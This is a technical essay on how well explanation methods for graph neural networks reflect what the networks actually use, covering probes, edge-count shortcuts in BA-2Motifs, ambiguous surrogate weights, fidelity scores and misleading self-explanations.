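A *probe* is a simple model fitted to predict a property of a graph from a trained network's internal vectors. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) used probes on molecules, for example to test whether a layer's output contains information about aromatic rings. In *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (2024), Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez used them to predict counts of triangles and squares.

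One experiment used 2,000 generated graphs, each with a random tree as its base. In one class, the tree had either a house or a three-by-three grid attached, and in the other it had both. A house contains one square and a grid contains four, so a network can classify the graphs by checking whether there are five squares. GIN classified every test graph correctly, and linear probes consistently predicted the number of squares better than any other property tested.

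Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues describe counting squares as necessary for this task. It isn't, because there is an easier way. They made sure that the average number of nodes was the same in both classes, but not the number of edges. If a single edge attaches each shape to the tree, the graphs have these properties:

| Attached to the tree | Squares | Triangles | Edges minus nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
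| Grid | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| House | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last column separates the classes as well as the number of squares does, and a network can compute it by halving each node's degree, subtracting 1, and summing over all nodes. If houses and grids are equally common in the first class, a linear probe given only this value would explain 93% of the variance in the number of squares.

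This could explain a result that puzzled Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues. They expected the first layer to contain no information about squares, since one round of message passing reaches only a node's neighbours, but their probes detected some. Each probe applied before pooling received the vectors of all nodes at once, so it could have summed the nodes' degrees itself.

In one of GIN's later layers, a probe could also predict the number of triangles. The network could provide this information without counting triangles, because the difference between the numbers of edges and nodes is 3 if there is no triangle, and 1 or 5 if there is one. A layer with ReLU units can easily compute the distance from 3. The probes show that information about squares and triangles is available in the network's vectors, but not that the network counts either shape.

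### One extra edge in BA-2Motifs

BA-2Motifs has a similar shortcut. Judging by the average number of edges, almost every graph seems to consist of a 20-node tree, one connecting edge and the attached shape, for a total of 26 edges if the shape is a house and 25 if it is a 5-cycle.

PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.explainer_dataset*, which generates new graphs of this kind, uses a single connecting edge, but it didn't produce the original dataset. A few of the original graphs may also be exceptions, because an average of 25.48 edges per graph puts the total for 1,000 graphs 20 edges below what is expected. Luo and colleagues list 51,392 edges in total, or 25.7 per graph if they counted every edge once in each direction.

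Apart from any such exceptions, the number of edges determines the class. In the toy network, each node's value after one round is 1 plus its degree. These values sum to 25 + 2 × 26 = 77 for a house graph and 25 + 2 × 25 = 75 for a 5-cycle graph. Since every graph has 25 nodes, the averages also differ, at 3.08 and 3.00. A network with sum or mean pooling can therefore separate the classes after one round, when no node's value depends on whether its neighbours share an edge.

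The GIN in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* made no mistakes on the test graphs. It uses sum pooling, so it could work this way. Yuan and colleagues used a GCN with mean pooling for BA-2Motifs. A GCN scales messages by the nodes' degrees, so its average isn't simply the number of edges, but it still depends on the degrees. Perfect accuracy on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a network detects triangles or houses.

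### Max pooling

GNNAnatomy's network takes the maximum over all nodes, so it can't add up the degrees. If the values were just degrees, the maximum would usually come from a hub in the random base, whichever shape was attached. For max pooling to distinguish the two classes, some entry in the node vectors has to be reliably higher for at least one node in the house graphs than for any node in the 5-cycle graphs, or the other way round. The network therefore has to respond to what surrounds a node, which makes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that it uses the triangle more plausible.

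The network still can't detect the triangle itself. Suppose we take two copies of a house graph from BA-2Motifs, remove the edge between the peak and the left wall-top node in each, and connect each peak to the left wall-top node of the other copy. Every node still has neighbours of the same colours as before, so all the vectors stay the same, but the two triangles have become a single six-node ring. The new graph has 50 nodes, no triangles and no houses.

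The maximum over these 50 nodes is the same as the maximum over the original 25, because the same vectors occur, each twice as often. GNNAnatomy's network therefore gives the new graph the same probability of belonging to the house class as the original, whatever the network's weights. Mean pooling would also give both graphs the same probability. The network responds to a pattern of degrees around a node, which in BA-2Motifs happens to occur where there is a triangle.

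### Varying triangles while keeping degrees fixed

Attaching other five-node shapes to the same trees could show how much a trained network relies on degrees. The graph with two hubs and three shared neighbours is useful because it has six edges and the same degrees as the house, but no triangle. A triangle with a two-node tail has only five edges, the same number as the 5-cycle. The last two columns of the table show how two simple rules would classify each graph.

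| Attached shape | Edges in the whole graph | Triangles | Rule based on edges | Rule based on triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 26 | 1 | House class | House class |
| 5-cycle | 25 | 0 | Cycle class | Cycle class |
| Two hubs with three shared neighbours | 26 | 0 | House class | Cycle class |
| Triangle with a two-node tail | 25 | 1 | Cycle class | House class |

BA-2Motifs contains only the first two shapes, for which the rules always agree. The connecting edge should join nodes of the same degree in each comparison, so that the house and the two-hub graph still have matching degrees as part of a larger graph.

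Some graphs of the fourth kind may already exist. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version of BA-2Motifs in which a third of the graphs have one edge missing from the attached shape. A house without one of its walls is a triangle with a two-node tail. A house without the base of its roof is a 5-cycle, so a test on these graphs would have to exclude those cases.

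If a network assigns the two-hub graphs to the house class, it isn't relying on triangles. If it doesn't assign them to that class, it still may not be relying on triangles, because the two nodes with three neighbours share an edge in the house but not in the two-hub graph, and a network can detect this difference after two rounds without detecting a triangle. A stricter test would also match the degrees of each node's neighbours, then those of the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Once all the colours match, as they do for the prism and K₃,₃, the network has to give both graphs the same output. Such tests can show how much of a node's surroundings the network uses, but no test will find a standard message-passing network that responds to triangles as such.

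## Whether a surrogate's weights show what the network uses

A large weight on the triangle in GNNAnatomy's surrogate means that the triangle's frequency helps to predict the network's output on the graphs in the dataset, but not that the network uses triangles. On BA-2Motifs, the network can't use them, because rewiring two copies of a house graph can remove both triangles without changing the network's output. The triangle's frequency falls to zero in the new graph, so a surrogate that relies on that frequency would lean towards the cycle class, even if it agreed with the network on every graph in the dataset.

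The weights may still point to something close to what the network uses. How close depends on how many other patterns would have predicted the output equally well.

### How much the frequencies overlap

Because the frequencies of each size add up to 1, at most 26 of the 29 numbers can vary independently.

Frequencies of different sizes are related too. Ugander, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Subgraph Frequencies*, use a slightly different definition that includes disconnected patterns. They write $s(F,G)$ for the share of all node sets of the right size in graph $G$ that induce the pattern $F$. The frequency of a small pattern is then a weighted sum of the frequencies of the patterns $H$ of any one larger size:

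$$s(F,G) = \sum_{H} s(F,H)\, s(H,G)$$

In the house, two of the five four-node sets induce a triangle with a tail, and one of the four three-node sets in that pattern is a triangle. The other four-node sets contain no triangles. The triangle's frequency is therefore 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10, which matches a direct count, since the roof is the only triangle among the house's ten three-node sets. GNNAnatomy leaves out disconnected sets, so the equation doesn't hold exactly for its frequencies, but the four-node frequencies still contain much of the information in the three-node ones.

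Edge density, the share of node pairs that have an edge between them, constrains the frequencies further. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the shares of three-node sets with one, two and three edges, the density is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + x_3$$

Ugander and colleagues combined this with a known lower bound on the number of triangles to prove that $x_2$, the share of three-node sets that form paths, is at most about $3p(1-p)$ in large graphs. The limit is about 27% at a density of $p = 0.1$ and reaches its maximum of about 75% at $p = 0.5$.

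Real graphs occupy only a small part of the range that these limits allow. Ugander and colleagues examined 51,000 Facebook graphs with 50 nodes each, and as many with 100 and with 200 nodes. A third of them showed the friendships among one user's friends, a third those within a group, and a third those among the people attending an event. At each size, the three-node frequencies lay near a single curve, close to the one for random graphs in which every edge has the same probability $p$. On the random-graph curve, the triangle's frequency by GNNAnatomy's definition is about

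$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)} = \frac{p}{3-2p}$$

In a random graph, the expected share of triangles among connected three-node subgraphs is 0.04 at a density of 0.1 and 0.25 at a density of 0.5. The Facebook graphs had more triangles than the random ones, but in a dataset like this, a surrogate with a large weight on the triangle may be measuring density indirectly.

Sociologists found the same overlap earlier. Faust (2007), in *Very Local Structure in Social Networks*, studied 82 networks of people and other animals, with relations such as friendship, advice and dominance. The ties have directions, so there are 16 possible three-node patterns. Faust compared the counts of these patterns with those expected from simpler properties: the density, each individual's number of outgoing or incoming ties, and the numbers of pairs with ties in both directions, one direction or neither. The simpler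 properties accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the three-node patterns.

The overlap was even greater in networks where each person could name only a limited number of others. In these networks, a single dimension captured 99% of the three-node data, and density explained over 96% of the variance along that dimension, according to *Triadic configurations in limited choice sociometric networks* (2008).

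These results seem to conflict with plenty of evidence that people tend to form triangles. *A puzzle concerning triads in social networks* (Faust, 2010) examined 159 networks to resolve this. The pair counts restrict the three-node patterns to a narrow range, but within that range most networks still differ significantly from chance, so the three-node patterns contain some information that the pair counts don't.

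An experiment by Ugander and colleagues shows how useful that information can be. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the three kinds of Facebook graph at sizes where the kinds being compared have about the same average density. The table gives the classifier's accuracy; chance is 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | Friends or event, 75 nodes | Friends or group, 400 nodes |
|---|---|---|
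| Edges only | 0.487 | 0.482 |
| Three-node frequencies | 0.719 | 0.647 |
| Four-node frequencies | 0.751 | 0.755 |

The frequencies clearly contain information beyond density here, but Ugander and colleagues chose these sizes so that density wouldn't help. In most datasets, nobody has controlled for density.

Counts for individual nodes are also partly redundant. Graphlets with up to four nodes, including the single edge, have 15 orbits, or distinct positions. *Graphlet correlation distance to compare small graphs* describes a method that uses only the 11 non-redundant orbits. With up to five nodes, 56 of the 73 orbits are enough, according to *Comparing directed networks via denoising graphlet distributions* (2022).

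An equation gives the number of paths in a graph from the degrees and the number of triangles. Similar equations hold for individual nodes, so different sets of counts can give a surrogate the same information.

### Different weights with the same output

The linear surrogate of June 2025 has 58 weights and two constants, counting one constant for each class. Many settings of these 60 numbers give exactly the same probabilities for every graph but different explanations. This follows in a few lines from the surrogate's formulas.

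With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the class scores:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}}$$

Adding the same number $u_g$ to the weight of graphlet $g$ in both classes raises both scores by $u_g f_g(G)$, so the difference between them stays the same. But it changes the graphlet's activation (its weight times its frequency), which can change the explanation for a class.

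In the earlier example with three-node graphlets, the path was the explanation for the house class because its activation was 0.86, compared with 0.57 for the triangle. Adding 3 to the triangle's weight in both classes raises its weight for the house class from 4 to 7 and its activation to 7 × 1/7 = 1. This makes the triangle the explanation, although the surrogate's output stays the same for every graph.

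The contrasting explanation avoids this problem. A graphlet's contribution to the gap between the classes is the difference between its two weights times the difference between its two average frequencies, and adding the same number to both weights doesn't change their difference.

However, the contrasting explanation is vulnerable to a different change. Because the frequencies of one size add up to 1, adding a number $k$ to every weight of that size in one class raises the class's score by exactly $k$ for every graph. Subtracting $k$ from the class's constant then restores the original score:

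$$(b_c - k) + \sum_{g} (w_{c,g} + k)\, f_g(G) = b_c + \sum_{g} w_{c,g}\, f_g(G)$$

The sums run over the graphlets of that size, and the other terms of the score don't change. If the class is class 1, each graphlet's contribution to the gap changes by $k$ times the difference between its average frequencies in the two classes, a difference that varies between graphlets.

This example uses only the four-node graphlets in the house and the 5-cycle. The weights for the house class are −2 for the path, 7 for the 4-cycle and 3 for the triangle with a tail, and the weights for the cycle class are all zero. The table shows the contributions before and after shifting all the four-node weights for the house class by the same amount and adjusting the constant to compensate.

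| Graphlet | Original weights | 2 added to each | 2 subtracted from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-node path | 1.2 | 0 | **2.4** |
| 4-cycle | **1.4** | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Triangle with a tail | 1.2 | **2.0** | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The three surrogates give identical probabilities for every graph, but each has a different contrasting explanation. A user would conclude that the network relies on squares, triangles, or a shortage of paths, depending on which surrogate training happened to produce.

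Such a shift is harmless for the two three-node graphlets, because "a larger share of triangles" and "a smaller share of paths" mean the same thing. With six or 21 graphlets, the alternatives aren't equivalent.

Together, these two kinds of change leave at least 33 of the 60 numbers undetermined. The surrogate's output can determine at most 27, one for each of the 26 independent frequencies plus one for the constant.

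In practice, the surrogate's weights are even less determined, because some frequencies are almost proportional to each other across a dataset. Moving weight from one of these frequencies to the other hardly changes the surrogate's predictions. The auxiliary graphlets in the 2025 version reveal some of these overlaps, but they don't show which of the overlapping graphlets the network responds to, if any.

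### Interpreting a cosine similarity of 0.93

A surrogate can only explain the network to the extent that it reproduces the network's output. For the surrogate of September 2024, Lu and colleagues measured this with the *cosine similarity* between the network's probabilities $p$ and the surrogate's probabilities $q$:

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_c p_c q_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c p_c^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c q_c^2}}$$

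The result is 1 if the probabilities are identical, and 0 if the two models are certain of different classes. It can also be close to 1 when the models predict different classes. For example, if the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the surrogate gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the cosine similarity is 0.956.

The next table shows the reported cosine similarities. To give a sense of their size, the last column shows the probability the surrogate would give a class at each similarity if the network were certain of that class for a single graph.

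| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Surrogate's probability if the network's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-Binary | 0.9322 | 0.72 |
| MUTAG | 0.9939 | 0.90 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.9681 | 0.79 |

The cosine similarity for Reddit-Binary is lower than the one for the two models that predict opposite classes, but it doesn't distinguish a surrogate that often predicts the wrong class from one that is only less confident than the network. If the surrogate always gave a probability of 0.72 where the network gave 1, the two would agree on the class of every thread.

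A surrogate that ignores its input and gives every thread the same probabilities would also do well on the Reddit threads, because about 82% of those used in 2024 were discussions. If the network assigns the same share of threads to that class and is always certain, such a surrogate can reach an average cosine similarity of 0.84. If the network instead always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8, the surrogate can reach 0.92, nearly as high as the reported value.

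The result for BA-2Motifs is more convincing. The two classes are equally common there, so the corresponding values are 0.71 and 0.86, well below 0.9681.

The 2025 version also uses the mean squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. These have a similar weakness, since they are only 0.0225 and 0.045 for the two models that predict opposite classes. The share of graphs for which the network and the surrogate predict the same class would be easier to interpret.

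### Ten retrainings

Lu and colleagues partly address the worry that the choice of graphlet is arbitrary. They retrained the surrogate ten times on BA-2Motifs, each time with 15 randomly chosen graphlets, always keeping the triangle available. Five of the surrogates selected the triangle, and the other five selected a related graphlet, the triangle with a tail.

The ten surrogates agreed on triangles, which would be unlikely if their weights were mostly noise. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

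The even split between the two graphlets may come from the random selection. With 15 graphlets to choose from and the triangle always available, the triangle with a tail is available about half the time. If the surrogate used the triangle with a tail whenever it was available and the triangle otherwise, we would expect each to be used in about five runs out of ten. If so, always supplying the triangle made it look more important than it was. Runs without the triangle would show whether the surrogate needs it. It probably doesn't, since the 4-cycle and the house also occur in every house graph and in none of the others.

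The runs also provide little evidence about whether weights can shift without changing the output. With only 15 graphlets, the frequencies of graphlets of one size usually no longer add up to 1, so shifting all their weights would change the output. Retraining with all 29 might not reveal the problem either. Plain gradient descent changes weights only in directions that affect the output, so it never shifts them in the ways described above. Surrogates that start from small random weights would therefore reach nearly the same explanation, even though many others are equivalent.

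The more basic limitation is that all ten surrogates imitated the same network on the same graphs. A classifier that only counts edges could assign nearly every BA-2Motifs graph to the same class as the network does. A surrogate trained on that classifier's output would then have almost the same data to learn from and would probably select a triangle too. Running GNNAnatomy on such a classifier would be a useful control. If the explanation were the same, it would reflect the dataset rather than the network.

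### Checks that would help

*Regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights during training. Penalising the sum of the squared weights would remove the exact ambiguities, because only one of the equivalent settings has the smallest sum. Each graphlet's weights for the two classes would become equal and opposite, and repeating the training would give the same explanation.

But the penalty's criterion for selecting that explanation is unrelated to the network. In the example with the four-node graphlets, the shift that gives the smallest squared weights makes the path the contrasting explanation, with a contribution of 2.8 out of 3.8 (leaving out graphlets that occur in neither graph). A penalty on the absolute values of the weights would tend to keep one of several overlapping graphlets and drop the others, which would shorten the explanation but hide the alternatives. Regularisation therefore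 makes the weights reproducible, but a user still needs other evidence that they describe the network.

A second check is to measure how often the surrogate and the network agree on graphs outside the surrogate's training set, as the GraphTrail paper does for its formulas. Lu and colleagues don't describe a separate test set for the surrogate. Such a test matters most for MUTAG, where a surrogate with almost 30 parameters is trained on at most 188 molecules and could fit some of their peculiarities.

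High agreement on new graphs from the same dataset would show that the surrogate predicts the network's output well, but the frequencies would overlap just as much in those graphs. A more informative test would include graphs in which the candidate patterns do not occur together, such as a tree with a triangle attached but no house.

The simplest check is to train the same kind of surrogate on only the numbers of nodes and edges, and see how much the graphlet frequencies improve on this baseline. For BA-2Motifs, the improvement would be close to zero, because the number of edges alone separates nearly all the graphs.

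The baseline would be just as interesting for MUTAG, where Lu and colleagues conclude that fused rings matter. In a connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms, plus one. Without hydrogens, nitrobenzene has nine atoms and nine bonds, so it has one ring, while 9-nitroanthracene has 17 atoms and 19 bonds, so it has three. A surrogate that receives only these two totals can calculate the number of rings exactly. It also avoids the reversal in which the ring's frequency falls as rings are added. If this surrogate matched the network as well as the graphlet surrogate does, the graphlets would add little evidence that the network responds to the shape of the rings.

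If the graphlets did improve on the baseline, the next step would be to find out which of them contain the extra information. Ugander and colleagues suggest a way to do this. For each graph, they calculated how far its frequencies were from those of a random graph with the same density, and added these differences to their classifier's inputs. With the four-node frequencies, this raised accuracy from 0.751 to 0.765 in the first task and from 0.755 to 0.769 in the second. A surrogate that received only the differences, with density as a separate input, would be less able to use triangle frequency as a substitute for density.

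## What deleting a pattern shows

Correlations and surrogate weights come from unaltered graphs, so they can't separate patterns that always occur together. Deleting one pattern and checking whether the prediction changes could help separate them, and researchers use such tests on marked subgraphs, motifs and graphlets. But deleting a pattern also changes the rest of the graph, so a change in the prediction may be due to those other changes.

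### Two fidelity scores

Let $p_c(G)$ be the probability the network gives to its predicted class for graph $G$. Let $S$ be the explanation and $G \setminus S$ the graph without it. The two standard scores are

$$\text{Fid}^+ = p_c(G) - p_c(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = p_c(G) - p_c(S)$$

both averaged over many graphs. A high Fid⁺ should mean that the explanation is *necessary*, since the network loses confidence without it. A low Fid⁻ should mean that it is *sufficient*, since the network remains confident with nothing else.

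The earlier molecule has a ring, a nitro group and a chain. The network's probability was 0.9 for the whole molecule, 0.4 for the nitro group alone, 0.2 for the ring alone and 0.1 for neither. If the explanation is the nitro group, Fid⁺ is 0.7 and Fid⁻ is 0.5. If it is the ring and the nitro group together, Fid⁺ is 0.8 and Fid⁻ is 0. But an explanation that marks the entire molecule, including the irrelevant chain, gets the same two values. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* warns that Fid⁻ is biased toward explanations with many redundant edges.

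Testing whether a pattern is necessary by deleting it can miss patterns the network uses. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so that group's Fid⁺ is zero.

Even the smallest sufficient subgraph may reveal little about how a classifier decides. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) uses the term "trivial explanation" for a subgraph that merely preserves the prediction, and shows that very different classifiers can share one. Suppose one classifier accepts any graph with at least one edge, and another accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge. A single edge with its two endpoints satisfies both, so it doesn't show which classifier made the decision.

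### Setting a frequency to zero

These formulas don't apply directly to graphlet frequencies, because a frequency is a number rather than a part of the graph. Lu and colleagues therefore ran their September 2024 deletion test on the surrogate, setting the graphlet's frequency to zero.

Deleting a graphlet also removes every larger graphlet that contains it, so the method sets the frequencies of all of them to zero. For the triangle, this affects 19 of the 29 frequencies: those of the triangle itself, three of the six four-node graphlets, and 15 of the 21 five-node graphlets, including the house.

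In BA-2Motifs, this deletion lowered the surrogate's confidence in the house class by 0.3052 on average. Lu and colleagues take the drop to confirm that the triangle matters. However, the test removed the house's frequency along with the triangle's, so it can't support their further conclusion that the network uses the triangle rather than the whole house. The altered description also matches neither class, because it still contains the square from the house but no 5-cycle.

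Deleting a larger graphlet also lowers the frequencies of the smaller graphlets inside it. For a five-node graphlet, the method divides its frequency among the four-node graphlets it contains, using a softmax of their frequencies, and subtracts each share. In a graph consisting only of a house, the house's frequency is 1, and the path, square and triangle with a tail have frequencies of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The square's share is 0.29, so its frequency falls to −0.09 unless the program stops at zero. The error is much smaller in a large graph, where the house is a tiny share of the five-node subgraphs.

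Lu and colleagues checked the procedure on MUTAG by deleting a ring. For each molecule, they looked for actual node and edge deletions that would produce the frequencies their method had calculated. The frequencies after these deletions had an average cosine similarity of 0.9996 to the calculated ones. This shows that suitable edits exist, but the researchers had chosen the edits to match the calculated frequencies.

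The more useful comparison is between the network's probabilities for the edited molecules and the surrogate's probabilities for the altered frequencies. Their cosine similarity was 0.9449, down from 0.9939 on the original molecules. If the network were certain of a class, the surrogate's probability for that class would be about 0.74 on the edited molecules and 0.90 on the originals. The surrogate was trained only on intact molecules, so a worse match on edited ones is expected, but the deletion test depends on how well it matches the network there.

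### Deleting edges and asking the network

The June 2025 version leaves the surrogate out of this test. Lu and colleagues delete the edges of the graphlet's copies from the graphs, run the network on the edited graphs and calculate both fidelity scores from its output. The surrogate's error therefore no longer affects the scores, and the test now uses graphs that can exist.

In the Reddit threads, deleting the question-and-answer pattern also created the branching typical of discussions, so a lower probability for the question-and-answer class could come from the lost pattern, the new one or both. For example, in the graph with two hubs and three shared neighbours, cutting one hub off from two of the neighbours leaves the other hub with three arms, one of which leads on to the first hub. This is the branched star, the top-ranked graphlet for discussions in 2024.

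Lu and colleagues also tested whether their edited graphs still resembled the originals, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). This measures the distance between two collections by comparing similarities within each collection with similarities between them. With $x, x'$ drawn from the original graphs, $y, y'$ from the edited ones, and $k$ for the similarity of two graphs,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

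A value near zero means that the edited graphs resemble the originals by the chosen measure of similarity. This matters because a network's output on graphs unlike its training data may be weak evidence of how it normally works. But an edited graph can also look normal because it now resembles graphs of the other class.

### Turning a house into a 5-cycle

The clearest example is in BA-2Motifs, where deleting the base of the roof turns the house into a 5-cycle, the other class's motif. The edited graph is an ordinary member of the cycle class, so a network that assigns it to that class is correct. The edit removed the triangle, but it also removed the square, created a 5-cycle and reduced the number of edges from 26 to 25, so nobody can attribute the changed prediction to the lost triangle alone.

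Lu and colleagues argue that removal doesn't introduce the other class's pattern in this dataset. That is true if one deletes all three sides of the triangle. This splits the house into a four-node path and a single node, at least one of which is disconnected from the base. The training graphs appear to be connected, so this edit avoids the other class's motif only by producing a graph unlike those in either class.

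The table compares several deletions from a typical house graph.

| Deleted | What is left of the house | Triangles | Squares | Edges in the whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | House | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Base of the roof | 5-cycle | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| One slope of the roof | Square with a tail | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| One wall | Triangle with a two-node tail | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| All three sides of the triangle | Four-node path and a single node | 0 | 0 | 23 |
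| One edge in the random base | House | 1 | 1 | 25 |

A classifier that only counts edges would assign every edited graph to the cycle class, even when the deleted edge was in the random base. Someone who deleted only triangles would see the prediction change each time and conclude that the classifier used triangles.

Comparing deletions is therefore more informative than making a single one. If the house joins the base at a wall-top node, deleting a slope and deleting the wall that meets it each leave 25 edges and the same number of nodes of each degree, but only deleting the slope destroys the triangle. If the prediction changes only when the slope is deleted, neither the number of edges nor the degrees alone can be the reason. The network must be using something about how the nodes around the triangle connect, though it still can't be detecting the triangle as such.

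Comparisons between graphlets also need to account for how much of the graph each deletion removes. Breaking the graph's only triangle takes one edge deletion, while removing every induced three-node path takes at least 12 of the 26 edges, because the remaining pieces can only be single nodes, single edges or triangles. The path would probably get a higher Fid⁺ simply because about half the edges are gone. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen edges would give a fairer baseline.

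### Removing an edge or silencing it

For explainers that rank individual edges, deleting an edge can mean either removing it from the graph or leaving it in place and setting its message to zero. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) proved in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the choice makes no difference for a GIN with sum pooling of messages, which adds neighbours' vectors without rescaling them.

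Removing an edge and silencing it have different effects in a GCN, the type of network that GNNAnatomy explains. A GCN divides each message by a number that depends on the degrees of the two nodes. In a bare house, the message from the peak to a wall-top node has a weight of 1/√12, or about 0.29. Removing the base of the roof lowers the wall-top node's degree, which raises the weight to 1/√9, or about 0.33. Silencing that edge leaves the weight at 0.29. Removing an edge therefore also amplifies messages along the remaining edges of the nodes it connected.

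Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking of edges based on removal and another based on silencing, then scored each ranking by both methods. They used nine datasets, including BA-2Motifs, MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, and trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and network type. All nine GIN combinations gave the same results either way, as the theory predicts. For GCNs and a type of attention network, the comparison between the two rankings depended on the scoring method in 10 of 11 combinations. In nine of those 10, each ranking did better when scored by the method used to build it.

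This makes published scores hard to compare. The usual implementation of GNNExplainer silences messages, while GNNAnatomy deletes edges, so either test could favour one explainer for reasons unrelated to the quality of its explanation. With GNNExplainer's rankings, the choice of test changed the score in seven of the 11 combinations. Di Mauro and colleagues don't recommend one test over the other, but they ask researchers to say which one they used and to try both when neither clearly suits the research question.

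### When the planted motif is the wrong answer

One can also compare an explanation with the motif that the dataset's designers planted, without deleting anything. Many papers report this as *plausibility*, the overlap between the part of the graph that the explanation marks and the expected answer. But the designers know only what determines the label, and the network may have learned something else.

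*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) compares twelve explainers on eight types of network. In one dataset, half of the graphs have a grid attached to a random base. The expected explanation is the whole grid, but a single square is enough to separate the classes because the base contains no squares. An explainer that correctly marks one square would lose points for omitting the rest of the grid.

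A second dataset contains random graphs in three classes: those with one star attached, those with two, and those with three or four. Longa and colleagues tested their trained networks on the expected explanations alone, which were one to four separate stars without the random graph. Every network assigned all of them to the class with three or four stars. The stars alone are therefore not sufficient for the networks to predict the first two classes, although they define the label. It isn't clear whether the networks normally use part of the random graph or whether they misclassified the stars because the training data never included stars without it.

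They also call a network *lazy* if it learns to recognise only one of two classes and predicts the other whenever evidence for the first is missing. In a dataset where one class has a house or a grid and the other has both, they found good explanations only for the class with both. For the other class, explanations that matched the planted shape had low fidelity, and those with high fidelity included parts of the random base.

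Fidelity scores can go wrong in this situation. One example is the toy edge-counting network with one round and sum pooling, if it predicts the house class when the total is above 76.

| Input | Total | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| House graph | 77 | House |
| House alone | 17 | Cycle |
| 5-cycle graph | 75 | Cycle |
| 5-cycle alone | 15 | Cycle |
| Random base alone | 58 | Cycle |

The planted house appears necessary but not sufficient in the house graph, while the planted cycle appears sufficient but not necessary in the 5-cycle graph. The network applies the same rule to both graphs and detects neither shape. The results differ because every deletion lowers the total, which pushes the prediction towards the cycle class.

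### Explanations that explain nothing

Researchers can test fidelity scores by applying them to explanations known to be wrong. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to self-explaining networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and another classifies the graph from it.

In their main example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the class. The first part of the network can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The second part predicts the class from the selected node's colour. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include the nodes it counted.

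Azzolin and colleagues proved that several popular self-explaining designs can reach the best possible accuracy even when their explanations highlight irrelevant nodes. They also deliberately trained networks to do this. On MUTAG, the manipulated networks were 77% to 80% accurate, about the same as normal ones, and their explanations closely matched the irrelevant nodes chosen in advance.

Such an explanation can pass the sufficiency test. If only the green node remains, the first part can select only that node, and the second part gives the same answer as before. The next table shows how often different tests rejected the misleading explanations, averaged over three types of network. An ideal test would reject all of them.

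| Dataset | Delete the explanation (Fid⁺) | Keep only the explanation (Fid⁻) | Randomly delete edges outside it | Swap the rest for another graph's | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 21% | 19% | 6% | 2% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits | 50% | 82% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 5% | 50% | 72% | 99% | 96% |
| Sentences | 24% | 36% | 8% | 11% | 55% |

Azzolin and colleagues propose a new measure, EST, which tests sufficiency against all of these ways of altering the rest of the graph instead of just one. It is the most reliable measure overall, but it still misses about half of the misleading explanations on two datasets.

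The edge-counting classifier shows why several kinds of alteration are better than one. Suppose the explanation for a house graph is the house. Moving the house to another random base of the same size leaves 26 edges, so the prediction stays the same and the house appears sufficient. Deleting one edge from the base changes the prediction, which shows that the house isn't sufficient. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, had already found that an explanation that does well on one measure of faithfulness may do badly on another.

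The theorem doesn't apply to GNNAnatomy or GNNExplainer, because the networks they explain don't select a subgraph. The results still weaken a common argument for relying on planted or expert-chosen answers. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* prefers human annotations to fidelity scores when reliable annotations exist, partly because deletion produces unfamiliar graphs. But Azzolin and colleagues trained networks whose explanations closely matched the human answer even though the networks also relied on other information. An explanation that agrees with an expert's is therefore believable but may not describe the network accurately.

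### Testing the pattern that the user sees

GraphTrail's chemically invalid pictures illustrate a separate problem with logical rules. The internal concepts in a rule may predict the network's output well even if the pictures shown to the user match no real graph. Geng and colleagues, who developed LogicXGNN, therefore proposed *data-grounded fidelity*, which replaces the internal concepts with the subgraphs shown to the user and counts how often the rules then predict the same class as the network on real graphs. A graph counts as an error if it satisfies the rules for no class or for more than one.

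GLGExplainer scored 39% on Mutagenicity by this measure and 0% on a dataset of film collaborations. One reason is that a pattern for one class was part of a pattern for the other, so any molecule with the larger pattern satisfied both rules.

A score can still be misleadingly high. GraphTrail scored 50% on the blood-brain barrier data because no molecule contained its invalid subgraphs, so its rules assigned every molecule to the same class. That gives 50% when both classes have equal weight in the score. Geng and colleagues therefore added a measure called *coverage*, which counts only correct predictions that rest on valid subgraphs. GraphTrail's coverage was 0% for both classes, while LogicXGNN's was 48% for one and 98% for the other.

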